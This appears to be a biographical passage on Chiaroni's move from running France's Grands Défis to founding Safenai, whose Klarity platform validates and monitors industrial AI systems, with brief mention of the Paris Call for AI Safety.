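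By late 2026, much of the public debate in France was about the developers of these models. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. That complaint is close to Chiaroni's view that principles need proof, but it concerns whether people can stop a powerful system, which was never the Grand Défi's subject.

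One reply is that factories and vehicles need guarantees regardless of what happens with chatbots, and that a programme with a limited budget had good reason to concentrate on them. SystemX has also started to extend the Confiance.ai method to generative AI through its CSIA project. This extension is most convincing where a company gives the model a fixed task, but it does little to address concerns about a model that anyone can use for almost anything.

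### Founder of Safenai

Chiaroni was still director of the Grands Défis in October 2022. By February 2025 he was managing director and founder of Safenai, a company that sells software for checking industrial AI. No dated record has been found of any post he held in between.

Chiaroni signed an opinion piece in the newspaper *La Tribune* just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. IRT SystemX's *Without trust, AI will remain an industrial mirage* (2025) lists him among 20 signatories, together with Pons, Juliette Mattioli of Thales and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide. SystemX summarised their message as a call to recognise that industry needs trust before it can adopt AI on a large scale. Chiaroni had made that argument for years as a public official, and he now also had a commercial interest in it.

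Safenai is a spin-off of the CEA and SystemX. Companies can use its online platform, Klarity, to validate an AI system before deployment and monitor it afterwards. According to CEA's *SafenAI, a SaaS platform for industrial IA lifecycle governance* (2025), the software came out of several years of research at the two institutes. Klarity tracks performance, robustness, explainability, data quality, uncertainty and possible bias. The company had three founders, one of them a CEA employee, and a joint laboratory with the CEA to keep improving the product. The CEA did not name the founders, so it is unclear whether Chiaroni was the employee.

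Monitoring a system in service is a practical response to the limits of testing that Chiaroni described in 2021. Engineers who cannot test every situation in advance can watch for signs that the system has moved outside the conditions it handles well. They may notice a failure only after it has begun, so a critical system also needs a safe way to stop or hand over control.

The CEA explained the need for Klarity by stating that only 15% of industrial AI projects reach implementation, which it blamed on a lack of proof that they are safe and reliable. It gave no source for the figure. Projects also fail because of cost, poor data or weak demand, and the CEA was promoting a product that supplies proof of safety and reliability, so its statement is not the best evidence of how much each cause matters.

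Safenai joined Minalogic, a French digital technology cluster, on 28 April 2026. Minalogic's *Safenai*, the latest dated record of Chiaroni's position, names him as the company's chief executive and lists its markets as defence, energy and building, and manufacturing.
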